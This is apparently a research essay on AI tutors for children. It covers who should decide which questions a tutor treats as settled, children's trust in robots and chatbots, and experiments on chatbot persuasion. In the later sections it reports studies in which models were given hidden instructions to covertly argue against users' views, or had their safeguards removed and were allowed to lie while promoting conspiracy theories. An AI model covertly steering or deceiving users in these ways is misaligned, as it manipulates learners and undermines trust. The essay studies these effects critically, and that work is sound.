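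An AI tutor can accommodate much of this by attributing religious claims to the people who hold them. If an eight-year-old from a Muslim family asks what happens after death, the tutor can tell her what Muslims believe and mention that other people believe different things. It does not have to raise doubts she has not expressed. A Catholic school could reasonably have the tutor explain Catholic doctrine in detail, as long as it presents the doctrine as the Church's teaching and answers honestly if a student asks whether everyone agrees. Neither parents nor schools should be able to make the tutor tell a child that the Earth is 6,000 years old. That would damage the child's ability to judge the matter later, and she would have no way of knowing that someone had changed the answer.

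### Who should decide for a tutor sold in many countries

Human teachers make these judgements one classroom at a time, under local law, while the maker of a tutor used in Texas, Turkey and Germany makes many of them at once, for places with different rules. Holocaust denial, for example, is a crime in Germany but protected speech in the United States. Bruen and Grammes (2016), in *Controversial Issues in the Political Classroom*, observe that "militant" democracies, which actively defend themselves against their enemies, may limit debate more than democracies that emphasise freedom. The Beutelsbach principles have been translated into languages from Turkish to Korean, but they don't settle where those limits lie.

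No AI laboratory, government or group of users should decide alone which questions a tutor settles. An AI laboratory knows its model best but has no public mandate. Governments have more legitimacy, at least in democracies, but some would use the power to protect themselves from criticism. Users' complaints are a poor guide too. In a US survey experiment, *Americans’ Attitudes about Political Neutrality in Public Schools*, Torres (2026) found that 57% of 537 adults wanted public schools not to promote any specific political views. He also showed participants a story about a teacher who told his class how he had voted. Partisans were about one and a half times more likely to object when the teacher supported the other side. If a company adjusted its tutor until complaints stopped, it might learn only which opinions were popular among its customers.

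Dividing the decision by type of question would make more sense. On factual questions, the tutor should give the same answer everywhere, based on what experts in the field agree on. The company could publish how it classifies the most disputed questions and why, and let outside specialists from several countries challenge those classifications. An education ministry could still decide at what age pupils study evolution, but it could not have the tutor describe evolution as doubtful.

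A tutor should leave moral, political and religious questions open by default. A country's schools could have the tutor teach the basic rights in its constitution as shared civic commitments, while acknowledging that some people reject them. If local law bars the tutor from discussing a question, the tutor should tell the pupil so, because pretending there is nothing to discuss would deceive her.

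If a government refused these terms, the company would have to choose between losing the market and misleading children. Bertucio's objection also applies to the company's list, which would reflect the assumptions of whoever wrote it. People who reject those assumptions would see the default as steering. Publishing the list would at least let parents, teachers and governments see what they were disagreeing with, though it would not make the list neutral.

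## How readily children and adolescents take beliefs from machines

A tutor that presents an open question as settled does more harm if learners believe it. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have studied how children decide whom to believe. They later ran similar experiments with robots, voice assistants and chatbots. Nearly all of this research concerns facts, such as the name of an object or the answer to a sum, rather than opinions.

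### Selective trust

Children cannot check most of what they learn. A six-year-old cannot meet Julius Caesar or see a germ, so she has to rely on what other people tell her about them. Selective trust is the ability to choose whom to believe. In a typical experiment, a child watches two adults name familiar things. One calls a ball a ball, and the other calls it a shoe. The adults then give different names for an object the child has never seen, and the experimenter notes which name she accepts.

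By the age of four, children tend to side with the adult who was right before. *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (Orticio, Meyer and Kidd, 2024) cites research showing that children this young also consider how often each person was wrong. Three-year-olds are less flexible, trusting someone who is always right but being slow to forgive a mistake, according to *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020).

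Children give more weight to accuracy as they get older, even when the stakes are high. *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* (2025) describes a field experiment in which strangers tried to get children aged three to six to leave with them. Most five- and six-year-olds refused if the stranger had given wrong information, but accuracy made less difference to the younger children. *When children can explain why they believe a claim* (2024) reports that doubt about surprising claims also grows with age.

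*The Effects of Teacher Rewards and Their Types* (2025) describes two ways children can judge whether to believe someone. They may rely on a general impression of the person, or they may work out what the person is likely to know. A child who relies on general impressions might believe an AI tutor about history because it was kind about her spelling.

Young children also judge speakers by their confidence. *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies in which preschoolers avoided learning from people who were repeatedly wrong or unsure, but kept trusting someone who admitted not knowing some things and was confident about others. Judging by confidence works well with honest adults, because they usually sound sure when they have reason to be, but a chatbot can phrase a wrong answer exactly as it phrases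 a right one.

Older adolescents may be less impressed than younger ones by a chatbot that sounds confident. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 learners aged 8 to 18 build chatbots and set how confident each one sounded. Those aged 10 to 13 chose higher settings than those aged 14 to 18, who associated trust more with openness about limits. Some of the younger group deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers, and still called them trustworthy because the chatbots did what their makers wanted. The two age groups had only 39 learners in total, so the difference is tentative.

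Young children already treat some machines as experts. Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, asked 310 children aged four to six to choose between a voice assistant, such as Alexa, and a person. The person was another child in one experiment and a teacher in the other. On questions such as why lights turn on, one source gave a real explanation and the other gave a circular one ("because the switch is turned on"). In both experiments, the children preferred to ask the assistant and preferred its explanations. Children who chose the teacher did so more often when the teacher gave the better explanation, but on most measures the quality of the assistant's explanation made no difference.

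That comparison gave the assistant an advantage, because each child judged the device she knew best against a picture of an unfamiliar teacher. Six-year-olds also leaned more towards the teacher than four-year-olds did.

A few years later, children begin to distinguish between kinds of expertise. In *The Minds That Matter*, Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) showed robots to 287 children aged six to nine. They told the children that one robot could think and remember, another could feel love and sadness, and another could feel hunger and pain. The robots otherwise differed only in colour. Children began to rate the robots differently between ages seven and eight. They trusted the thinking robot over the one with emotions on factual matters, but not on social matters. A company that advertises its tutor as a wise and caring friend might therefore lead children to trust the tutor on personal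 questions as well as on schoolwork.

### Going along with a group of robots

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch sat one volunteer among several actors and asked everyone to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The answer was obvious, but in 12 of the 18 rounds all the actors gave the same wrong answer. Volunteers went along with them in about a third of those rounds.

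Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, repeated this experiment with three small humanoid robots in place of the actors. They first tested 60 adults, of whom 20 did the task alone, 20 sat with three human actors and 20 sat with the robots. The adults who sat with human actors were less accurate in the 12 critical rounds than those who were alone, and 83% of their errors matched the actors' answer. The adults who sat with robots did about as well as those who were alone.

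The researchers then tested children aged seven to nine at a primary school in Plymouth, England, where 21 did the task alone and 22 did it with the robots. The children with robots were less accurate in the critical rounds, and 74% of their errors there matched the robots' answer. If they had guessed, about half of their errors would have matched, because there were only two wrong lines. Their accuracy did not fall in the six rounds when the robots were right, so the robots were not merely distracting them.

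This is a small, early study. No children did the task with other children, so it doesn't show whether the robots swayed them more or less than classmates would have. Vollmer and colleagues also accept that the children may have been deferring to the adult who brought the robots. In other versions of Asch's experiment, people resisted the group far more if one other member disagreed with it or if they could write their answers in private. A pupil who types to a chatbot at home has no audience and faces one machine rather than a unanimous group.

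The children may not have believed the robots, and may have named the wrong line even though they saw the right one. A pupil would be doing something similar if she wrote the opinion her tutor seemed to want but kept her own.

### Learning from a machine that makes mistakes

In other experiments, children have been harder to sway than adults. Flanagan and colleagues had 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults play a word game online with either a robot or a woman. In each of eight rounds, the partner said which of three made-up words named a strange object, and then the player chose a word. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four, and players found out the answer after every round.

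In the first round, when the children knew nothing about their partner, about 62% followed the robot and 61% followed the woman, compared with the roughly 33% expected from guessing. Most children still followed their partner after one wrong answer. After two, most groups were no more likely to pick the partner's word than if they had guessed. Older children trusted their partner less than younger children and adults did, and became even more doubtful once their partner made errors.

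Differences in age and task may explain why these results seem to conflict with those from Plymouth, where the adults resisted the robots and the children did not. The Plymouth children were mostly older. They could see the right answer but felt pressure to say something else, and they got no feedback. In the word game, players could not know the answer in advance, but a buzzer sounded when their partner was wrong. A child could therefore stop relying on a machine after watching it fail, and still go along with one whose answers she has no way to check.

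On open questions, learners get no signal that a tutor has answered badly. If a 13-year-old asks about eating meat and gets a slanted reply, nothing happens afterwards to lower her trust in the tutor.

After giving a wrong word, some partners in the word game admitted the mistake, some admitted it and apologised, and some boasted of having done it on purpose. Older children kept trusting a robot for longer if it apologised, although its next answer was just as wrong. Chatbots apologise readily when a user corrects them, so a tutor's apology could preserve a learner's trust even if its answers become no more accurate.

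Studies disagree about whether children prefer robots or people as teachers. In a guessing game with 94 Italian children, Di Dio and colleagues found little difference overall, though three-year-olds leaned towards the person and seven-year-olds towards the robot. For *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, Li and Yow (2024) tested 120 children aged three to five in Singapore. The children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate adult. When the source was inaccurate, the younger children trusted the adult more than the robot, while the older ones made little distinction. In *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans*, Dolan (2024) reports on an experiment in which three- to six-year-olds favoured the robot when it contradicted a person.

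### Judging a chatbot's answers

The robots in these games gave very short answers, whereas a chatbot writes whole paragraphs, and pupils often judge an answer by how well it is presented.

Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, showed 26 American middle-school girls screenshots of five answers from an early version of ChatGPT. Three were wrong, including a multiplication whose result was about a thousand times too small. The girls judged these wrong answers correct 59% of the time. They were most often convinced by a set of instructions for a word-processing task, which 73% of them accepted, partly because the steps were numbered. Some girls believed the multiplication because ChatGPT had shown its working.

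The working helped other girls to catch the error. In one of the two workshop groups, a few girls noticed something odd in the working and did the sum themselves, and others copied them. In that group, 36% accepted the answer, compared with 67% of the other group, where very few tried the sum. So showing the steps protects pupils only if they go through the steps themselves.

Current models rarely get such sums wrong, but well-presented answers still persuade older students. *From initial trust to critical reconstruction* (2026) reports interviews with 21 upper secondary students about using AI in science. Sixteen described trusting an answer at first because it was fluent, technical and confident. One student said that an explanation with the right terms was enough, because they had no prior knowledge to test it against. Students who felt surer of their science knowledge were less inclined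 to trust answers for these reasons.

Younger children show the same pattern. Dangol, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AI just keeps guessing*, cite research in which children who knew a lot about Pokémon or Star Wars readily caught ChatGPT's mistakes on those subjects. They also mention a class of American eighth-graders researching prophets who copied down an AI-assisted search result about Moses getting chocolate stains out of T-shirts. In their own study, 21 children aged 6 to 11 solved puzzles made of coloured squares, then compared their solutions with an AI model's. Even children who could not yet read fluently quickly spotted the model's errors, because they could see what the grid should look like.

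A missing argument is harder to spot than a wrong colour in a grid. One-sided answers to open questions are therefore likely to have the most influence on learners who know least about the subject, who are often the ones asking.

Software can prompt pupils to check an answer. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, gave 12 children aged 8 to 10 a biology game with an AI helper whose suggestions were partly wrong. The children could accept each suggestion, look for evidence or question it. Of the 11 children with usable records, one accepted the suggestion, three looked for evidence and five questioned it. Every version of the game offered these choices, so the experiment cannot show whether having them made the children more careful.

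Outside experiments, many adolescents say they neither trust AI nor check it. For *Use and perceptions of Artificial Intelligence among adolescents in Bradford, England*, Yap, Orben and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,443 pupils aged 12 to 15 at three schools, most of them from deprived areas and of Pakistani heritage. While 39% said they did not trust AI's answers at all and only 4% trusted them entirely, 47.5% never verified them. About a quarter of the pupils never used AI, and some of these may have answered "not at all" and "never" for that reason. Still, pupils who call AI unreliable can copy its answers anyway, and their distrust gives them little protection if it never leads them to check.

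A machine's appearance can also affect how suspicious pupils are of it. *Deception detection in educational AI* (2024) reports how Japanese middle-school pupils responded to a robot teacher that used generative AI and misled them. When the robot had a human face, only one pupil's comment expressed suspicion, and it was about whether people can eat penguins. When it had an anime face, many pupils questioned what it told them, and one compared it to a telemarketer. These written comments don't measure belief, but they suggest that misleading teaching could be harder to notice when the tutor looks more human.

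### A tutor that is nearly always right

As AI models improve, pupils will see fewer mistakes. That will help them learn history and fractions, but it may make them less careful.

Orticio and colleagues tested how encountering errors affects how children treat a later claim. In one experiment, 60 children aged four to six heard ten statements about animals in an electronic book and judged whether each was true. All ten were true for half the children, and some were false for the rest. All the children then heard a claim about cartoon aliens, that "all zorpies have exactly three eyes under their glasses". They could check up to 20 zorpies, one at a time, before deciding whether to believe the claim.

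Children who had heard only true statements checked 2.17 zorpies on average. Those who had heard some false ones checked 6.63, and a few looked under all 20 pairs of glasses. In another experiment, 62 children aged four to seven heard statements presented as search results in different voices, with between 0% and 80% of them false. The more false statements the children had heard, the more they checked, and the oldest adjusted their checking the most.

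The claim about zorpies was true, so the extra checking changed nothing, but it would have mattered if the claim had been false. Suppose two of the 20 zorpies did not have three eyes. A child who checked two at random would find an exception about one time in five, while a child who checked seven would find one about three times in five. Orticio and colleagues explored the same point in a simulation using the children's actual choices. They warn that giving children only clean information may weaken their natural scepticism.

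The children in these experiments carried their doubts over from animals to aliens. If trust carries over in the same way, months of correct answers about fractions could make a pupil less inclined to question her tutor about religion, although its accuracy in maths is no evidence that it is right about religion. The experiments do not test this directly, and the older children who distinguished between thinking and feeling robots might trust a tutor on one subject without trusting it on the other.

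The experiments do not support having a tutor slip in a few errors to keep pupils alert. The children knew they were judging whether statements were true, and the statements were about animals they already knew. Even so, those who heard a mixture of true and false statements got about 15% wrong. If a tutor hid an error in a history lesson, some pupils would believe it, mostly those who knew least.

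Planting errors would also be deception, and therefore manipulation, even if the aim was to make pupils think for themselves. It could damage deserved trust. The girls in Solyst's workshop believed ChatGPT too readily at first, then became disillusioned with it when they saw its mistakes. A pupil who discovers that her tutor misleads her on purpose has reason to doubt its accurate answers too, such as those about vaccines.

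A tutor can give pupils the same practice openly. It could tell a pupil that one of the next five statements is false and ask her to find it. It could also say how sure it is, since Ozturk and colleagues cite a study in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty. When the tutor makes a real mistake, it could show the pupil how she might have caught it. Nobody knows yet whether such exercises would make her check claims a month later, because the zorpy experiments measured checking in the same session.

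### The impressionable years

Adolescents' political views may be easier to change than adults'. According to the impressionable years hypothesis, political attitudes are most open to change in late adolescence and early adulthood, roughly from 17 to 25, and much less open afterwards.

Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin published the best-known test of the hypothesis in 1989. They used American election surveys that interviewed the same people more than once to estimate how stable attitudes were at each age, after allowing for random error in the answers. Attitudes were least stable among the youngest adults. Stability then rose quickly and stayed high for the rest of life.

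An older study suggests that changes at this age can last. In the 1930s, the psychologist Theodore Newcomb followed students at Bennington, a women's college in Vermont. Most came from conservative families and met liberal teachers and classmates there. Many moved to the left, and most of those were still on the left when Newcomb traced them about 25 years later. More recently, Yair Ghitza, Andrew Gelman and Jonathan Auerbach modelled decades of American presidential voting and estimated that political events affect people most between the ages of 14 and 24.

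Other research suggests that people stay open for longer. In 1991, Tom Tyler and Regina Schuller found that after dealing with legal and political authorities, older people changed their views of them about as much as younger people did. Penny Visser and Krosnick himself reported in 1998 that attitudes were easier to change in early and late adulthood than in middle age. Many of the Bennington women later chose husbands and friends who shared their new politics, which could also explain why their views lasted.

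Attitudes may also settle earlier than the hypothesis claims. In 2020, Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey found that when American adults were surveyed repeatedly, most changes in their answers did not last. If adults mostly return to views they already held, they must have formed many of those views when they were younger.

We can't tell from this evidence how easily an AI tutor could change a 14-year-old's politics. Election surveys usually start at 18, and the hypothesis is mainly about wars, recessions, colleges and other experiences that surround a person for months or years. If a tutor shifts a 14-year-old's opinion about taxes in one conversation, many other influences could later shift it back, because she is still open to change. But a tutor that she uses every school day until she is 18, and that always leans the same way, would be closer to the sustained influence of a college like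 Bennington.

### The missing evidence on opinions

There is very little direct evidence on whether AI changes minors' opinions. The experiments above measured whether children and adolescents accepted the name of an object, the length of a line or an answer to a factual question. None measured whether talking to an AI system changed what they thought about politics, religion or right and wrong. The Japanese study comes closest, since its robot was meant to mislead pupils, but it too concerned factual teaching.

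Researchers have run such experiments with adults. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants' moral judgements shifted after short conversations and still differed two weeks later. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that one openly persuasive conversation had a much larger effect than two months of covert attempts.

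The effects on minors are not necessarily larger than those on adults. Children know less about most subjects and may have weaker opinions to defend, which should make them easier to persuade. But they may also pay less attention to a long argument, forget it sooner, or distrust AI, as many of the Bradford pupils said they did. Children and adolescents probably also differ from each other. *A race to belief* (Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas, 2025) found that university students preferred AI's guidance on facts and people's guidance on personal matters. A 13-year-old could likewise give more weight to a tutor's reply about eating meat if she treats the question as factual rather than personal.

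The gap exists partly because it would be hard to justify randomly assigning 13-year-olds to a chatbot that tries to change their religion. Researchers could instead ask pupils for their views on several open questions before and after a year with a tutor their school already uses, and compare their answers with those of similar pupils who use a different tutor or none. Nobody would have to persuade a child of anything, and the study could reveal a slant that the tutor's makers had not noticed.

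Such a study would have to be large. The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted adults' views by only 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on the typical spread of people's answers. A simple comparison would need roughly 13,500 pupils in each group to reliably detect an effect that small, though asking about their views beforehand would reduce that number. A study of a few hundred pupils could find no change even if a tutor used by millions was slowly shifting all their views in the same direction.

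## How far a conversation with an AI moves opinions

Experiments with adults show that one conversation with a chatbot can shift political opinions further than campaign advertising usually does, at least when researchers instruct the chatbot to persuade. A field experiment from November 2026 suggests that opinions shift much less when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. How far an AI tutor shifts a learner's opinions likely depends largely on which of these situations the lesson resembles.

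### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three of these experiments, covering 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 AI models and 707 political issues.

Each participant first rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a treatment group, which chatted with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, or a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statement again. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If the treatment group averages 58 in the final rating and the control group averages 49, the conversation moved opinions by nine points.

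The control group shows how much people's answers change without the conversation, for example because rating a statement makes them think about it. Because participants are randomly assigned, the groups should be alike apart from the conversation.

The average effect was 9.4 points, or 15.2 among people who at first disagreed with the statement. Participants needed to complete only two exchanges to be paid, but they averaged seven, over about nine minutes.

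### Why the conversations persuade

Participants who talked with a model changed their opinions more than those who read a 200-word persuasive message it wrote. Conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, moved opinions 41% further than its message did, and conversations with the later GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. Both differences were about three points on the 100-point scale.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, while models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two techniques that campaigners and psychologists have recommended did worse than the simple instruction to persuade: moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories. In general, models persuaded more when they made more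 checkable claims, by about 0.3 points per extra claim.

That is only a correlation, but a later experiment tested the idea more directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 56 elite competitive debaters tried to change people's minds by text message. The debaters chose the issues and had weeks to prepare, but AI models still beat them by 4.6 points. The models averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its advantage disappeared, though the debaters had also been coached by then.

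A tutor that writes short replies and waits for the learner to respond might sway her less than one that sends a page of arguments. But telling a model to pack in facts does not always make it more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested this instruction on four models. It made little difference to three of them and made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive. All four models were still more persuasive than a campaign video. On whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state residents pay, the chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points on average and the video by about 14.

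Training also affects how persuasive a model is. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training, the laboratory's further training, and found a 3.5-point difference in persuasiveness. They estimated that ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points. They also had a second model predict which of at least 12 draft replies would shift the participant most, and sent that one. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9. An education company could therefore make its tutor more persuasive without meaning to or noticing, just by moving to a new version of the underlying model.

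Gains in persuasion usually came with a loss of accuracy. Fact-checking software, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all claims as accurate. But under the fact-heavy instruction, only 62% of claims from the newer version of GPT-4o were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims, not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may make fewer errors when given the same instructions.

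Personalisation added surprisingly little to the models' effect on opinions, 0.4 points on average and never more than one. The researchers gave some models the participant's opening rating and reasons, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. The small effect is weak reassurance about a tutor that keeps a learner model, because a year of a pupil's conversations would give it far more information than a few survey answers.

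### Candidates, morals and behaviour

Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to move than opinions about policies, at least in the United States. Hause Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before three national elections, published in *Nature* in December 2025. According to *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims.

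Chatbots can shift moral judgements too, though the evidence is thinner. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, students and other young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a more lenient view of the acts they had judged harshly and a stricter view of those they had judged mildly. On a nine-point scale, the harsh ratings fell by about half a point and the mild ones rose by more than one point. Participants found this chatbot no more or less convincing than a neutral one, so they may not have noticed that it was steering them.

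When people rate something twice, extreme first ratings tend to move towards the middle, which could produce the same pattern. The researchers report that further checks ruled out this explanation, but the result for stricter judgements comes from only 26 people.

Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and found that the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In a second experiment, arguing from information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get people to sign a petition. A pupil might decide that eating meat is wrong and keep eating it, or give it up for a week without being convinced.

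### How long the shift lasts

Part of the effect usually fades within weeks. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the election experiments, about a third of the shift remained some weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. The moral judgements in Hong Kong had not moved back at all after two weeks, but a study of 53 people cannot measure fading precisely.

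A four-point shift from a short chat is large if it lasts. But a month is a small part of a learner's time at school, and none of these follow-ups measured what happens when a learner hears the same slant again before the first effect has worn off. Repetition could renew the effect, or she could get used to the argument and stop responding to it.

### Persuasion that corrects false beliefs

An AI's ability to change minds is useful when a belief is false. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI model clearly weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and that the reduction had not faded two months later. Researchers had long doubted that evidence could do much to change such beliefs.

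*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments, with 2,193 American adults, on why talking with an AI can weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing, gave their evidence and rated their confidence in it, which averaged about 81 out of 100. The AI then responded to each person's reasons. In one of the experiments, confidence fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 among people who chatted with the AI about an unrelated topic. Of those who had leaned towards believing the theory, 23% ended up leaning against it.

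In the other experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. The usual version lowered people's confidence in the theory by 10.9 points. A model that tried to persuade people without evidence or reasoning lowered it by only 3.8 points, although it still told them the theory was false. A model told to inform people rather than persuade them lowered it by 11.6 points, which was not statistically different from the usual version.

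If a pupil says that astronauts never landed on the moon, the tutor does not have to try to win her over. It can explain the evidence and answer her points, which gives her reasons she can examine. A long exchange does not seem essential either, since a single message written for the participant kept about 79% of the effect.

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 participants talked with a model that the researchers described as either an AI tool or a human expert. It worked about equally well either way, so people were not simply deferring to a computer. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* found that such conversations also work on conspiracy beliefs about health, and that knowing the other party was an AI, if anything, made them less effective.

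But a model can also spread the kinds of beliefs it is good at correcting. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model that they allowed to lie argue for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. The researchers had removed this model's safeguards, but the standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects. People who heard the case for the theory rated the arguments as stronger and reported learning more new information than those who heard the case against it.

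When the model was told to use only accurate arguments, belief rose by just 4.6 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory, but still fell by 11 when it argued against one. One newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote conspiracy theories. After a second conversation that corrected the false claims, participants believed the theory less than they had at the start.

Requiring a tutor to be accurate helps a great deal on settled questions, where most of the good evidence is on one side. It probably helps much less on open questions such as whether to eat meat, because a one-sided reply can still be accurate throughout.

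Warning people about AI persuasion could offer some protection against it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed political topics with a model that argued against their views. Some first read a short warning that developers or others can prompt chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in opinion by about half, without significantly lowering people's general trust in AI.

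In *Just the Facts*, by contrast, telling conspiracy believers that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference. The two studies used different warnings and different topics, so we can't conclude from them that warnings weaken one-sided arguments without weakening good corrections. A school could easily show pupils such a warning, but nobody has tested whether it works on them.

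### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic they might never have raised themselves. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla, tested a chatbot that had to wait for a suitable moment in a conversation before trying to persuade someone.

Researchers built a chatbot much like the commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks. For the covert group, they gave the model a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per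 conversation, and only where it fitted naturally. A control group used the chatbot without the instruction. The third group also used it without the instruction, but at the end had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The single open conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (SD) towards the side the chatbot argued for, about ten times the 0.034 SD shift from eight weeks of covert argument. If opinions follow a bell curve, the covert effect would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 people up by about one place, and the open conversation would move them up by about 14. The true covert effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about twice the 0.034 SD estimate.

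One reason for the gap is that the model mentioned a basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had seen no mention of it, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to everyone's version of the chatbot. By the end, 60% had seen at least one.

A short calculation shows how much this explains. The figure of 0.034 is an average over the whole covert group, including the 40% who never saw a mention. If the instruction had no effect on those people, then all of the effect came from the other 60%:

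0.034 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD per exposed person

That is still less than a sixth of the 0.36 SD from one open conversation. The paper's estimate is slightly higher, at 0.068 SD, because it counts only conversations in which the model argued its assigned side. By either estimate, if the same passing mentions had reached everyone, they would have closed no more than about a tenth of the gap.

Most of the rest seems to come from how weak the mentions were. The sentences about a basic income typically came to 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words in the open chat. The third of participants whose earlier conversations had suggested the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their opinions did not shift more.

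Timing may also have widened the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas a covert mention could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had a suitable conversation within the last day, the covert effect was about 0.1 SD, although this group may have differed in other ways. The researchers had planned another survey a month later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small, so we don't know how much of the 0.36 would have lasted.

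The covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. The paper suggests that this would deter a company from trying such a scheme, since customers could leave. The deterrent is weaker in a school, where a pupil who finds her tutor biased usually cannot choose another.

### When someone else chooses the topic

The same paper includes a test that looks more like schoolwork. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, chosen at random, they gave the model a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health and not to bring up the harms itself. For the others, the hidden instruction was to give the benefits and harms roughly equal weight.

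People who got the one-sided version ended up 0.168 SD more favourable to social media. That is about five times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument about a basic income, and a little under half the effect of the open conversation. The difference was 0.101 SD three weeks later and about 0.03 SD after nine weeks, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

The shift came mostly from two statements: that using social media too much harms young people's mental health, and that scientists agree social media is harmful. People in the one-sided group agreed less with both. The effect on what they thought scientists believed was still detectable eight weeks later. A learner with a mistaken idea of what experts think would find it harder to tell which questions are settled.

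The researchers did not register this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main experiment. They also compared the one-sided instruction with a balanced one, rather than with a chatbot given no such instruction. That comparison is still useful for tutors because it estimates what a learner would gain from a balanced reply.

No one has run this test in a classroom, but a lesson is probably closer to it than to ordinary chatbot use, where political topics are rare. The paper cites figures showing that elections and voting came up in about half a percent of American users' conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in September 2026. But when a teacher sets a paragraph on whether the voting age should be 16, all the pupils who use the tutor for it discuss voting, and they have to stay on the subject until they have written something, often using what the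 tutor told them. So they would lack the protection that people in the main experiment had because political topics rarely came up.

The comparison has limits. A pupil also hears from her teacher and classmates and may read a textbook, any of which could correct or reinforce a slant. She may be in a hurry and forget the argument as soon as she hands in the work. The social media test also relied on a hidden instruction to persuade, which most tutors presumably do not have. We would need separate evidence to know whether a slant that nobody asked for can move opinions as far.

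### Why the figures do not carry over to minors

All the participants in these experiments were adults. The average age was 47 in the eight-week study, and even in the Hong Kong sample it was nearly 23. Children and adolescents might change their opinions more or less than adults do. The experiments with debaters hint that knowledge matters. AI models' advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. A 13-year-old usually knows less about housing policy than either group, but the pattern may not hold at that age.

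The researchers also paid people to take part. Paid participants probably read more carefully than a pupil finishing her homework late at night, so the published effects would be larger than the effect on her. But pupils have an incentive too, and may write whatever they think will earn a better mark.

In many of the experiments, participants also knew what the model was meant to do. In the election studies, they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and the results might not hold in real political settings (Nature Asia, 2025). Knowing this could make people resist, as the warnings did, or report a change because they think the researchers expect one. Pupils who trust a tutor to teach them have not been warned that it might try to persuade them.

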